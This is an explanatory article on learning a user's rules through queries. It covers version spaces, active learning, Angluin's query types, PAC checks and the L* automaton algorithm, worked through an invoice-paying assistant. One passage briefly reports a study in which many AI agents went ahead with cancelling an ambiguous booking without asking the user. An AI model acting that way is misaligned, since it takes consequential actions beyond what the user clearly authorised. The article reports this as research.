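# Asking about borderline cases to locate the boundary of a concept

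## Learning what someone means by asking about cases

Learning from queries is a branch of machine learning that studies how a program can find out what a person means by a category, or how they want a rule to apply, by asking them about particular cases. The person does not have to state the rule. They say, one case at a time, whether it falls inside or outside, and the program searches for a rule that fits the answers. Researchers have trained classifiers for text, images and speech this way, and more recently have taught AI assistants what an individual user wants. Much of the work is finding good cases to ask about. These tend to lie near the edge of the category, since the program can usually guess the answer for the others.

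### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm lets a software assistant pay some invoices without asking her first. She has a rough idea which ones, but she has never written it down. The *concept* is the set of invoices she would be happy for the assistant to pay without asking. Each invoice is a *case* (called an "instance" in the technical literature), and her answer for it, "inside" or "outside", is its *label*. The *boundary* separates the invoices inside the concept from those outside it. The assistant is the *learner*, and the owner is the *oracle*, a source of answers that theorists usually assume is never wrong.

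The assistant knows the amount of each invoice, which never exceeds $1,000, and three yes/no facts: whether the firm has paid the supplier before, whether the invoice matches a purchase order, and whether someone has confirmed delivery. It can only consider rules of the form "pay if the amount is at most some limit and certain of the facts hold." The limit runs from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $100, and a rule may require any combination of the facts, including none, so there are 10 × 8 = 80 rules. These rules make up the *hypothesis class*, the set of rules the learner can consider.

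The owner's real rule may not be among the 80. She might allow $500 for old suppliers and $100 for new ones, and then no series of questions would lead the assistant to exactly what she means. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) calls the choice of a language for describing rules crucial to success, then assumes that the language contains at least one description of the right concept. Much of the theory starts from that assumption.

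### What a few examples leave open

The owner begins with three examples. The first, an $80 invoice for which all three facts hold, is inside, but all 80 rules cover it, so it eliminates none of them. The second, a $250 invoice with all three facts, is also inside, which eliminates the 16 rules with a limit of $100 or $200. The third, a $900 invoice with none of the facts, is outside, which eliminates the two rules that require no facts and set the limit at $900 or $1,000.

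That leaves 62 rules. The rules that fit every answer so far form the *version space*. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, applied this idea in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The 62 rules differ widely. Under one, the assistant would pay $1,000 to a stranger as long as someone had confirmed a delivery. Under another, it would pay no more than $300, and only with a purchase order.

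Examples in ordinary language also leave a concept's boundary unclear. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a reader who likes articles about tennis. That reader may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a few sample articles will not show whether satire about tennis counts too.

The assistant should next ask about a $650 invoice with all three facts. Of the 62 remaining rules, 30 cover it and 32 do not, so either answer would eliminate about half. A $120 invoice with all three facts is a typical case that the owner could judge without thinking, but all 62 rules cover it, so her answer would eliminate none of them. Seven questions chosen for how evenly they split the rules would be enough to identify any of the 80 rules, with four for the limit and one for each fact.

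If the rules that fit the answers so far disagree about a case, the boundary might lie on either side of it. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) calls the set of these cases the region of uncertainty, and he illustrates the gain from asking near the boundary with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly drawn labelled points was right 70% of the time, because most of those points lay far from the line between the clusters. A classifier trained on 30 labelled points chosen close to its own current boundary was right 90% of the time. The demonstration is favourable because the labels came with the data, so nobody had to judge which cluster the points in the middle belonged to.

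### Two kinds of question, three sources of cases

A *membership query* asks whether one case is inside the concept, as when the assistant asks whether it may pay the $650 invoice. An *equivalence query* proposes a whole rule and asks whether it is right, and the oracle replies with either "yes" or a *counterexample*, a case that the rule labels wrongly. Angluin thought it reasonable to put membership queries to a human expert but doubted that an expert would answer equivalence queries correctly. The owner can judge an invoice in front of her, but to approve a rule she would have to consider every invoice it might allow.

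The learner can pick the most useful cases from a *pool*, such as last year's invoices. In a *stream*, the learner decides whether to ask about each invoice as it arrives. The learner can also make up a case and ask about it, which is called a *synthesized query*. Language models have made it much easier to make up cases, and Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) trace a shift in recent work from selecting cases to writing new ones in *From Selection to Generation*.

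### From oracles to users

Angluin's paper dates from the late 1980s, when researchers mainly studied what a learner could identify exactly and with how many questions. *Active learning*, in which the learner chooses which cases get labelled, took shape in the 1990s. According to Settles, Cohn and colleagues developed sampling from a stream, Seung and colleagues had a committee of rival models vote on each candidate case, and Lewis and Gale drew from a pool the cases their model was least sure of. The labels often came from paid annotators. In 2003 Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into research on human-computer interaction, according to *Power to the People* (2014) by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues. In Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, users painted a few strokes on an image, saw at once how the classifier separated foreground from background, and painted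 corrections where it had failed. Researchers could now watch ordinary users, and found them to be poor sources of labels. In one experiment described in *Power to the People*, people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

Language models then made it possible to ask in words. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to interview users for five minutes about which articles they would read, which e-mail addresses a website should accept and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one version, GPT-4 invented edge cases to ask about. The closest real counterpart to the invoice assistant comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They collected decisions from 205 people about sharing personal data with an AI agent and trained a model to predict such decisions.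 The model was right 66.9% of the time with no history from the user, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%. With fuller histories it reached 85.1% overall and 94.4% on the predictions it made with high confidence, which suggests automating the high-confidence decisions and asking the user about the rest. Products have been slower to combine the two. A survey by Michael and Roesner, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises, found that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and decisions by a language model, with little transparency or control.

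### Uncertain cases and unclear cases

"Borderline" can mean two things. A case is *uncertain* if the learner cannot predict how the person will label it, and *unclear* if the person cannot label it confidently or consistently. A case can be one without being the other. The table shows the assistant's situation when 62 rules remain.

| Invoice | Rules that cover it | The owner's response | Kind of case |
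|---|---|---|---|
| $650, all three facts hold | 30 of 62 | "Outside", at once: she wants to see anything over $500 | Uncertain |
| $120, all three facts hold; whisky for a client | 62 of 62 | Hesitates: is this a business expense or a favour? | Unclear |
| $250 from a plumber the firm has used before, work confirmed, no purchase order because a pipe had burst | 30 of 62 | Hesitates: she insists on orders, but nobody writes one in a flood | Both |

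The $650 invoice is the kind that theory has in mind. The learner lacks something, the owner has it, and one question transfers it.

The assistant would pay for the whisky without asking, because every surviving rule covers that invoice. The owner is bothered by the invoice's purpose, which is not among the four things the assistant has on record. A learner that looks for disagreement among its own rules will never find such a case. Either someone else has to notice it, or the learner has to consider a larger class of hypotheses.

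An unreliable answer about the plumber's invoice does more damage. The invoice splits the rules almost evenly, so a learner looking for informative cases asks about it first. Suppose the owner is thinking of the burst pipe and answers "inside", though on another day, thinking of her accountant, she would have answered "outside". Her answer eliminates about half the rules because of what she happened to have in mind. If the rule she would have settled on after reflection is among those eliminated, no later answer can restore it, because a version space can only shrink.

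Most research has set this problem aside. Settles lists an oracle that is always correct among the field's usual assumptions, which rules out unclear cases. Among the early exceptions, *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) allowed for a "fuzzy" boundary near which the answers to membership queries may be wrong. It showed that a learner can still succeed for some kinds of concept, including regions bounded by two flat surfaces. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues were hopeful because the typical examples a learner meets do not come from the fuzzy region. This is somewhat reassuring for a firm whose invoices are nearly all routine, but less so if a wrong payment on one of the few odd invoices would be harmful.

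Machine learning has a similar distinction. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it cannot. Epistemic uncertainty is high when one plausible model strongly favours "inside" and another "outside". Aleatoric uncertainty is high when all the plausible models put the chances near even. By their formulas, a neighbourhood of similar cases with one label of each kind scores 0.62 for epistemic and 0.38 for aleatoric uncertainty. With ten labels of each kind, the scores are 0.33 and 0.67, because the evidence now suggests that the labels really are mixed. They conjectured that a learner should choose its questions by epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) agrees, and reports good results with a measure that targets disagreement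 over the predicted label.

Aleatoric uncertainty is still not the same as unclarity. The learner estimates it from labels it already has, so it shows up only after similar cases have received conflicting answers. A single hesitant "inside" for the plumber looks the same as a firm one. The whisky invoice would score low on both measures because the routine invoices around it were all accepted by the owner.

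One recent set of labels suggests that unclear cases are not rare in decisions about what AI agents should do. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent might act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on the other seven. They agreed somewhat more on whether the agent should act at all than on what it should do instead. Their disagreement is only indirect evidence that the cases are unclear, since three people can each be quite sure and still differ. To find out whether a case is unclear to one person, someone has to ask that person about it more than once.

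An agent may also hesitate for a reason unrelated to the boundary. If the assistant does not know whether anyone confirmed delivery, it is missing a fact about the invoice, which the owner cannot supply by judging what she wants paid. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent look up such a fact when a search can settle it and ask the user when none can. In their tests, a user asked an agent to cancel a named passenger's booking, and the search displayed one matching record but reported that there were two. On tasks of this kind, 23 of 36 earlier agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted. The agent still needs to ask the user which booking she means. Pochampally separates such questions from requests for permission, such as whether the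 agent may permanently delete a file, and only the requests for permission are membership queries about what the user would allow.

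## How many questions an exact rule takes

Seven well-chosen questions were enough to identify any of the assistant's 80 rules. A different set of 80 rules could take 79 questions, because the number depends on how the rules overlap as well as on how many there are. Theorists study this number in the *exact learning model*, which Angluin set out in 1988. In this model, the oracle never errs and the target rule belongs to the hypothesis class. The learner has one guess. It succeeds if it always stops and names a rule that labels every possible case correctly, whichever rule in the class is the target.

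### Six kinds of question

Angluin compared six kinds of question. Five of them concern a whole rule, here called R.

| Query | What the assistant asks the owner | What comes with a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | May I pay this invoice? | Nothing further |
| Equivalence | Is R exactly right? | An invoice that R labels wrongly |
| Subset | Would you accept everything that R pays? | An invoice that R pays and she would refuse |
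| Superset | Does R pay everything you would accept? | An invoice that she would accept and R leaves out |
| Disjointness | Would you refuse everything that R pays? | An invoice that R pays and she would accept |
| Exhaustiveness | Would you accept everything that R leaves out? | An invoice that R leaves out and she would refuse |

The learner cannot count on a helpful counterexample, because Angluin requires a method to work with any counterexample the oracle picks. Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, notes that a subset query and a superset query together can replace an equivalence query. The owner may still want to ask the two separately, because a "no" to the subset query reveals a payment the assistant should not make, while a "no" to the superset query reveals only a payment it would needlessly withhold.

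Some of the less familiar questions come up in practice. In the early 1980s Shapiro built a debugging system that could ask a programmer whether any output would be correct for a given input and, if so, which. In Angluin's terms that is a disjointness query. Angluin also thought that questions about whole categories might suit some experts better than questions about single cases. To ask a radiologist about a combination of features using a single case, a program would have to produce a convincing X-ray that shows them. It may be easier to describe the combination in words.

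### Ten questions or a thousand

Suppose the owner cares only about the amount, and her limit is some whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. The assistant asks about an invoice for $513. If she accepts it, the limit is at least $513, and if she refuses it, the limit is at most $512. Either way, 512 possible limits remain. Each further question halves that number, so ten questions in all leave one. No method can guarantee finding the limit with nine, because nine yes/no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

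Now suppose the owner ignores the amount and looks at eight yes/no facts about each invoice. Her rule requires some of them, possibly all or none, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An invoice for which all eight facts hold satisfies all of these rules. The assistant starts from such an invoice and asks about eight variants, each with one fact made false. For example, her rule requires a purchase order if and only if she refuses the variant without one. These eight questions identify her rule, and again no method can guarantee success with fewer.

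Halving fails if the owner accepts only a single combination of facts. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, so there are as many possible rules as there were possible limits. But only one rule accepts any given combination, so each "no" eliminates only one candidate, and in the worst case the assistant hears "no" 1,023 times before it knows the answer. If all combinations are equally likely, it needs about 512 questions on average. Angluin proved that adding equivalence, subset and disjointness queries does not improve the worst case if the assistant may only propose rules from the class. Adding superset queries does, because if the assistant proposes a wrong combination, the only invoice it can have left out is the one it is looking for.

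A designer can usually get the same help simply by asking the owner for one invoice she has already paid. Collecting at least one accepted case before choosing questions is worthwhile, particularly if the concept covers a small part of the possible cases. Not every class has such a shortcut. Participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, constructed a class of N rules, the "double sunflower", for which a learner needs N − 1 queries in the worst case, even if it can use all six kinds of question.

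An accepted case is also useful when the assistant has many more facts on record than the owner considers. Suppose it has 1,000 facts about each invoice, and she has accepted one invoice and refused another. The assistant copies one of them, changes half of the facts in which they differ to match the other, and asks her about the result. Whether she accepts or refuses it, one of the original invoices got the opposite answer and differs from it in half as many facts as before. By repeating this step, the assistant needs at most ten questions to find two invoices that differ in a single fact and get different answers, so that fact matters. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes this kind of binary search as a way to learn any rule that depends on only a few facts. Servedio knew of no general method faster than trying every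 small set of facts for learners that see only random labelled examples.

### Rules with alternatives

Many rules can be met in more than one way. The owner might want the assistant to pay if an invoice has a purchase order and confirmed delivery, or if it comes from a known supplier and is under $200. A rule like this, which joins groups of "and" conditions with "or", is in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. It is *monotone* if no condition requires a fact to be absent, so an extra fact can never turn an accepted invoice into a refused one.

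Angluin adapted a method of Valiant's to identify any monotone DNF rule with equivalence and membership queries. Suppose the assistant records the four facts in the owner's rule and a fifth, whether the invoice shows a tax number.

1. The assistant begins with the rule "pay nothing" and asks whether it is right. The owner says no and produces an invoice that she would want paid. All five facts hold for it.
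2. The assistant removes one fact at a time and asks about each version. If she still accepts the invoice, the fact stays off, and if she refuses, the assistant puts it back. She accepts the invoice from an unknown supplier. She refuses it without the purchase order, and again without confirmed delivery. She accepts it at $200 or more, and then without a tax number.
3. The facts that remain are the purchase order and confirmed delivery, which form one complete condition of her rule. The assistant proposes "pay if there is a purchase order and confirmed delivery."
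4. The owner says no again. Her counterexample is a $90 invoice from a known supplier, with confirmed delivery but no purchase order or tax number. Three more membership queries reduce it to "known supplier and under $200."
5. The assistant adds this as an alternative, proposes the longer rule, and hears "yes."

The owner has answered three equivalence queries and eight membership queries. In general, a rule with *m* conditions over *n* facts takes at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *mn* membership queries. A rule with ten conditions over 50 facts therefore takes at most 11 equivalence queries and 500 membership queries, even though the number of possible rules is enormous.

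An assistant with access to a bank account can use the method's rule at any stage without paying an invoice that the owner would refuse, because the rule contains only conditions that belong to hers. The assistant may still hold back invoices that she would want paid. The guarantee against wrong payments requires that her answers are correct and her rule is monotone. If a fact always counts against payment, the designer can keep the rule monotone by recording its opposite, such as "no dispute is open" in place of "a dispute is open." If a fact counts in favour of some invoices and against others, the guarantee no longer holds.

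The number of questions depends heavily on whether the oracle gives counterexamples. Angluin constructed a class of monotone rules with 11 conditions over 20 facts for which the learner needs at least 1,023 questions in the worst case if the oracle answers its proposals with only "yes" or "no". Ten of the conditions are the same in every rule, and the eleventh is one of 1,024 combinations, so the learner has to try the combinations one by one. A single counterexample would reveal the missing condition. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (2026) gives a newer example of this dependence, a class of rules about strings for which membership queries alone can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the length of the strings. With equivalence queries as well, the number is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the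 sizes involved.

### Proposing whole rules is not enough

In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) proved that a learner using only equivalence queries cannot learn several important classes with polynomially many questions, even though counterexamples are so informative. Her proof uses *approximate fingerprints*. A fingerprint of a proposed rule is a case that the proposal labels one way and nearly all the possible target rules label the other way. An unhelpful oracle returns that case as its counterexample, so the learner can discard only the few targets that shared the proposal's mistake. If every proposal of reasonable length has a fingerprint, the oracle can keep answering this way for longer than any polynomial number of rounds.

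The single accepted combination is the extreme example, because each proposed combination is its own fingerprint. For DNF rules, Angluin showed that every rule of moderate length either accepts some invoice for which few facts hold or refuses some invoice for which few facts are missing. She then chose a set of target rules such that nearly all of them refuse any given invoice of the first kind and accept any given invoice of the second. The oracle can therefore answer any such proposal with an invoice that the proposal gets wrong but that rules out few of the targets. The same result holds for finite automata, which can describe rules about sequences of actions.

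These proofs assume that the learner must propose rules in the prescribed form. Without that restriction, it can use a majority vote, proposing to pay exactly those invoices that more than half of the remaining rules would pay. Any counterexample is an invoice the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, and ten proposals are enough for 1,024 rules of any kind. When the rule accepts only a single combination, the majority vote is to pay nothing, and the first counterexample is that combination.

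However, a majority vote over simple rules may not itself be simple, and Tamon notes that writing it out can take exponential space. The result may also not be a rule of the intended kind. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning how someone ranks several items. A majority vote over the surviving rankings, taken pair by pair, can put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking.

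Braverman and colleagues keep the restriction on proposals but question the assumption that the oracle is unhelpful. They compare an equivalence query to releasing a system whose users flag its mistakes, and users don't normally choose which mistakes to flag in order to slow the developers down. Suppose the counterexample is picked at random from the cases the proposal gets wrong. If the assistant proposes a wrong combination, it gets only two cases wrong, the combination it would wrongly pay and the one it wrongly leaves out. Each proposal then has an even chance of revealing the answer, and the search takes a few rounds instead of a thousand.

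They prove a similar result for every finite class, provided the choice of counterexample is *symmetric*, meaning it would stay the same if the proposal and the real rule changed places. The expected number of proposals is then proportional to the class's *Littlestone dimension*. This is the length of the longest series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every possible pattern of answers fits some rule in the class. The dimension is at most log₂ of the number of rules, and is 10 for the 1,024 spending limits and 1 for the 1,024 single combinations.

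Real users probably don't report both kinds of error equally. An owner who sees a wrong payment on her bank statement will complain, but she may not notice an invoice that the assistant failed to pay. If she reports only wrong payments, each complaint rules out only the combination just tried, and an assistant looking for the single accepted combination is back to 1,023 failures. Without meaning to, she gives the same answers as Angluin's worst-case oracle. A designer who relies on complaints should therefore also show the owner some of the invoices that the assistant held back.

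### When few questions are enough

Even with both membership and equivalence queries, some classes take more than polynomially many queries to learn. According to *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension*, Hellerstein and colleagues showed in the mid-1990s that a learner can identify the rules of a class with polynomially many of these queries if and only if the class has *certificates* of polynomial size.

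A certificate proves that a rule lies outside the class by listing cases such that no rule in the class agrees with it on all of them. For example, paying a $300 invoice and refusing a $200 one proves that someone is not following a spending limit. Proving that "pay nothing" is not a single-combination rule takes all 1,024 combinations, each labeled "outside", because any combination missing from the list could be the accepted one.

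Small certificates let the assistant use a majority vote even when the resulting rule is outside the class. The assistant classifies each case the way most of the surviving rules do. If the resulting rule belongs to the class, the assistant proposes it, and a counterexample eliminates at least half of the survivors. If it doesn't, the assistant asks the owner about every case in the certificate that proves this. Her real rule belongs to the class, so it must differ from the majority on at least one of those cases, and her answer to that case eliminates at least half of the survivors. With N rules and certificates of at most *q* cases, the assistant needs at most roughly *q* × log₂ N questions.

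*Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes* (Arias, Feigelson and colleagues, 2006) also gives the lower bound: no method can guarantee success with fewer than *q* questions. For the spending limits, *q* is 2, so the number needed is between 2 and 20, and is in fact 10. For the single combinations, *q* is 1,024, made up of 1,023 failures and a final question to confirm the rule. These bounds don't include computing time, and working out what the majority of the surviving rules would do may take far too long.

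The theorem lets a designer judge a rule language before anyone answers a question, and it shows that extending the language slightly can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Arias and colleagues found small certificates for rules in which each fact counts consistently for or against acceptance, and for Horn rules, which are lists of requirements such as "if the invoice is large and the supplier is new, there must be a purchase order." They then studied a larger class containing both kinds, made up of rules that become Horn rules when "true" and "false" are swapped for a suitable set of facts. The certificates for that class are exponentially large, so no way of choosing questions can keep the number of questions small.

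### Replacing approval with random cases

A program can answer equivalence queries if someone has already written the target rule in a suitable form. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out a regular expression, a formal pattern for strings, from labelled examples. A checking program compared each proposal with the true expression and returned strings on which they differed. Compared with ordinary prompting without counterexamples, this method raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 3.2% to 38.1% in one test set and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other. The gain came partly from having the model reflect on its errors and repair its proposals.

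The invoice owner has no such program, and she could not reliably confirm a whole rule herself. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls answering equivalence queries "almost always infeasible" in practice, even when the oracle is software that can answer any number of membership queries.

Angluin's substitute is to draw cases at random, have the owner label them, and compare the owner's labels with the rule's. A case where the labels differ serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the assistant treats the rule as approved. The number of cases depends on two tolerances, ε and δ. ε is the largest acceptable share of cases that the final rule gets wrong, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a rule that is worse than that.

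Suppose the proposed rule is wrong about more than a share ε of invoices. A random invoice then fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε, and *q* independent random invoices all fail to expose it with probability less than

(1 − ε)^*q* ≤ e^(−ε*q*).

If there were only one check, it would be enough to make this at most δ. But the assistant may propose several rules before one passes, and each check is another chance for a bad rule to slip through. Angluin therefore allows the first check a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and the *i*-th δ/2^*i*. However many checks there are, these add up to less than δ. Setting e^(−ε*q*) to at most δ/2^*i* and solving for *q* gives the number of random cases for the *i*-th check:

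*q*ᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2), rounded up.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the first check takes 20 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 73.8 cases, rounded up to 74. The second takes 88 and the third 102. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) divides δ in the same way but uses a looser formula, which would give 107 cases for the first check.

The number of cases grows much faster when ε shrinks than when δ does. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the first check from 74 cases to 153, while cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises it to 369. Checking a rule can also take many more questions than learning it. In the example with two alternative conditions, the assistant needed eight membership queries to find the conditions, but replacing its three equivalence queries would take up to 264 random invoices. The real number would be lower, since a check stops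 at the first counterexample. The check of "pay nothing", for instance, stops at the first invoice the owner accepts. The last check has to go through all of its cases, because a correct rule has no counterexamples.

### What the random check does not promise

An exact learner ends with a rule that is right about every case. A learner that relies on random checks ends with a rule that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), a standard Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule is wrong about at most a share ε of cases, provided that future cases come from the same source as the random ones. If the firm starts buying from abroad next year, last year's invoices no longer support the guarantee. Combinations of facts drawn evenly from all the possible ones, as in the work of Borchmann and colleagues, don't support it either, unless real invoices are spread just as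 evenly.

Under the PAC standard, errors are most likely to remain in rare cases. Servedio explains that the standard requires only approximate correctness because a learner might otherwise have to see every possible case to rule out an error on an unusual one. Suppose the assistant's rule is wrong only about large invoices from new suppliers, which make up one invoice in 100. The chance that 74 random invoices include none of these is 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%. Even if the check misses them, the guarantee holds, because an error rate of 1% is within the tolerance. But ε limits the share of invoices the rule gets wrong, regardless of how much money each one involves.

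When a rule accepts only a single combination, passing the check may mean little. If that combination appears in one invoice out of 100, an assistant that instead proposes a combination that never occurs is right 99% of the time. It has a good chance of passing the check, although it would never pay an invoice. Exact learning is hard for this class because the accepted case is so difficult to find, and PAC learning is easier partly because it does not always have to find that case. Similarly, if hardly any invoices fall between $500 and $600, random cases will not distinguish a limit of $500 from one of $600, but one membership query about a $550 invoice would.

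Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, keep the random sample but try to avoid labelling all of it. They have a language model write candidate programs that fit a user's examples, and they weight each candidate by how plausible the model rates it. They then draw a random set of unlabelled inputs and group programs that give the same outputs on all of them. The learner asks only about inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and it stops when one group holds more than half of the total weight. If the right program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and each answer supplies at least one bit of information, ten questions are enough, however small ε is. On a benchmark of programming tasks, the method improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples.

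The saving depends on the language model's estimates of which programs are plausible. If a wrong group of programs starts with more weight than the right one and fits every answer, the method returns the wrong group. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated weights limited the method's accuracy. Labelling the whole random sample is slower, but the result does not depend on a prior guess. If a rule fixed in advance is wrong about more than 5% of invoices, it has less than a 2.5% chance of matching the owner's labels on all 74 randomly chosen invoices, even if the assistant could never have considered the owner's real rule.

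## Learning rules about sequences of actions

So far the owner has judged one invoice at a time, but many rules for agents concern the order of actions. Suppose her assistant also writes letters to customers, and her rule is "nothing is sent unless it has been reviewed since its last edit." Whether the assistant may send a letter depends on what has already been done to it, so a case is a whole sequence of actions, such as "edit, review, send". A sequence is inside the concept if nothing in it breaks her rule.

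Sequences can be any length, so there are infinitely many cases and possible rules, and the assistant can't list the rules and keep halving the list. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, solves this problem for any rule that a finite automaton can express, using membership and equivalence queries to find the exact rule.

### The review rule as an automaton

A *finite automaton* reads a sequence one action at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of *states* it is in. To define one, a designer lists the states, the possible actions (the *alphabet*), the starting state, the next state for every combination of state and action, and the accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last action.

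The owner's rule needs three states: unreviewed, reviewed and violated. A new letter starts as unreviewed. Editing it leaves it in that state, reviewing it moves it to reviewed, and sending it moves it to violated. Once a letter is reviewed, reviewing it again or sending it leaves the state unchanged, but editing it returns it to unreviewed. No action leads out of the violated state, which is the only non-accepting state.

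Some rules, such as "Never send more letters than I have approved", need more memory than any finite automaton has. Unused approvals can pile up without limit, and the automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of them. If the owner never lets more than 20 pile up, a finite automaton is enough.

### A full run of L*

L* stores the owner's answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for the beginning of a sequence and each column for an ending, and the cell records whether the two together make an acceptable sequence. The upper rows are the beginnings that represent the states found so far, and the lower rows extend each of these by one action.

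L* starts with one upper row, for the empty sequence, and one column, for adding nothing. Its first queries are the empty sequence, "edit", "review" and "send". The owner accepts all of them except "send".

A table is *closed* if every pattern of answers in the lower part also appears in the upper part. This table isn't closed, because the row for "send" contains a "no" and the only upper row contains a "yes". L* moves "send" to the upper part and asks about "send, edit", "send, review" and "send, send". The owner rejects all three, since the violation has already happened.

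After seven questions the table is closed, and L* makes its first conjecture, an automaton with one state for each pattern in the upper part of the table. The automaton follows the rule "never send", so it accepts any sequence of edits and reviews and rejects any sequence that contains a send.

The owner says this is wrong and gives the counterexample "review, send". L* adds the counterexample and its beginning, "review", to the upper part and queries her about the five new extensions, all of which she accepts. A table is *consistent* if any two upper rows with the same pattern still match after the same action is added to both sequences. This table is now not consistent, because the rows for the empty sequence and "review" both contain a "yes", but adding "send" gives "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. The two rows therefore can't represent the same state, so L* adds "send" as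 a second column. Four of the 13 answers in that column are already known, and L* queries the owner for the other nine.

| Part | Beginning | Then nothing | Then "send" | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes | no | Unreviewed |
| Upper | send | no | no | Violated |
| Upper | review | yes | yes | Reviewed |
| Upper | review, send | yes | yes | Reviewed |
| Lower | edit | yes | no | Unreviewed |
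| Lower | send, edit | no | no | Violated |
| Lower | send, review | no | no | Violated |
| Lower | send, send | no | no | Violated |
| Lower | review, edit | yes | no | Unreviewed |
| Lower | review, review | yes | yes | Reviewed |
| Lower | review, send, edit | yes | no | Unreviewed |
| Lower | review, send, review | yes | yes | Reviewed |
| Lower | review, send, send | yes | yes | Reviewed |

The table is now closed and consistent. The upper part has three patterns, so the new conjecture has three states, and the extensions give the transitions between them. For example, "review, edit" has the same pattern as the empty sequence, so an edit leads from the reviewed state back to the unreviewed state. The owner confirms that the rule is right. She has answered 21 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

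### How the number of questions grows

If two rows have different patterns, some ending is acceptable after one beginning but not after the other, so any automaton for the rule must reach different states after the two beginnings. L* therefore never creates more than *n* states, where *n* is the number of states in the smallest automaton for the rule. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so L* makes at most *n* equivalence queries.

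The number of membership queries also depends on the number of actions in the alphabet, *k*, and the length of the longest counterexample, *m*. L* adds every beginning of every counterexample to the upper part of the table, which can grow to *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) rows. Each row has *k* extensions, and there are at most *n* columns, so the table has at most *n*(*k* + 1)(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) cells. For a rule with ten states and eight actions, and counterexamples of 100 actions copied from an agent's log, the limit is 81,900 questions.

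Rivest and Schapire found that most of these rows are unnecessary. Their version of L* searches the counterexample for a single action where the conjecture goes wrong. It picks a point in the sequence, replaces everything before that point with the short sequence that represents the state the conjecture has reached there, and queries the label of the new sequence. This label always matches the original if the point is at the start of the counterexample, and always differs if it is at the end. A binary search finds where the label changes, which takes about seven queries for a counterexample of 100 actions.

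In the conjecture, "review" leads to the same state as the empty sequence, so "review, send" gets the same answer as "send" alone. The owner accepts "review, send" but has already rejected "send", so "review" needs its own state. The learner adds only one row to the upper part of the table and one column, for the ending "send", which reduces the total from 21 membership queries to 16.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give the bound for this version as *n*²(*k* + 1) + *n* log *m*. The rule with ten states then takes at most about 970 questions instead of 81,900. Later algorithms need even fewer. *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2024) compared L* with a newer method called TTT on the same 28 small automata, using an oracle that made no mistakes.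 L* asked 6,393 membership queries in total and TTT asked 925. If the owner already has a similar rule for invoices or contracts, the learner can also start from it, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes for a family of algorithms called L#.

### Finding counterexamples by testing

Engineers mostly use these algorithms to find out how software behaves. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, mention learned models that revealed security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains how the queries work. For a membership query, the learner runs a sequence on the software and observes the software's response. In place of an equivalence query, engineers use *conformance testing*, which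 means running many sequences on the software and looking for one where the response differs from what the conjecture predicts.

This part usually takes the most work. If the real rule may have up to *d* more states than the conjecture, a tester has to try every series of up to *d* + 1 actions from every state of the conjecture to be certain of finding any error. The missing states may work like a combination lock, which opens only after one particular series. For the conjecture "never send", allowing for one more state means trying all nine pairs of actions from both states, including "review, send". With eight actions and three possible extra states, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 series of four actions to try from each state.

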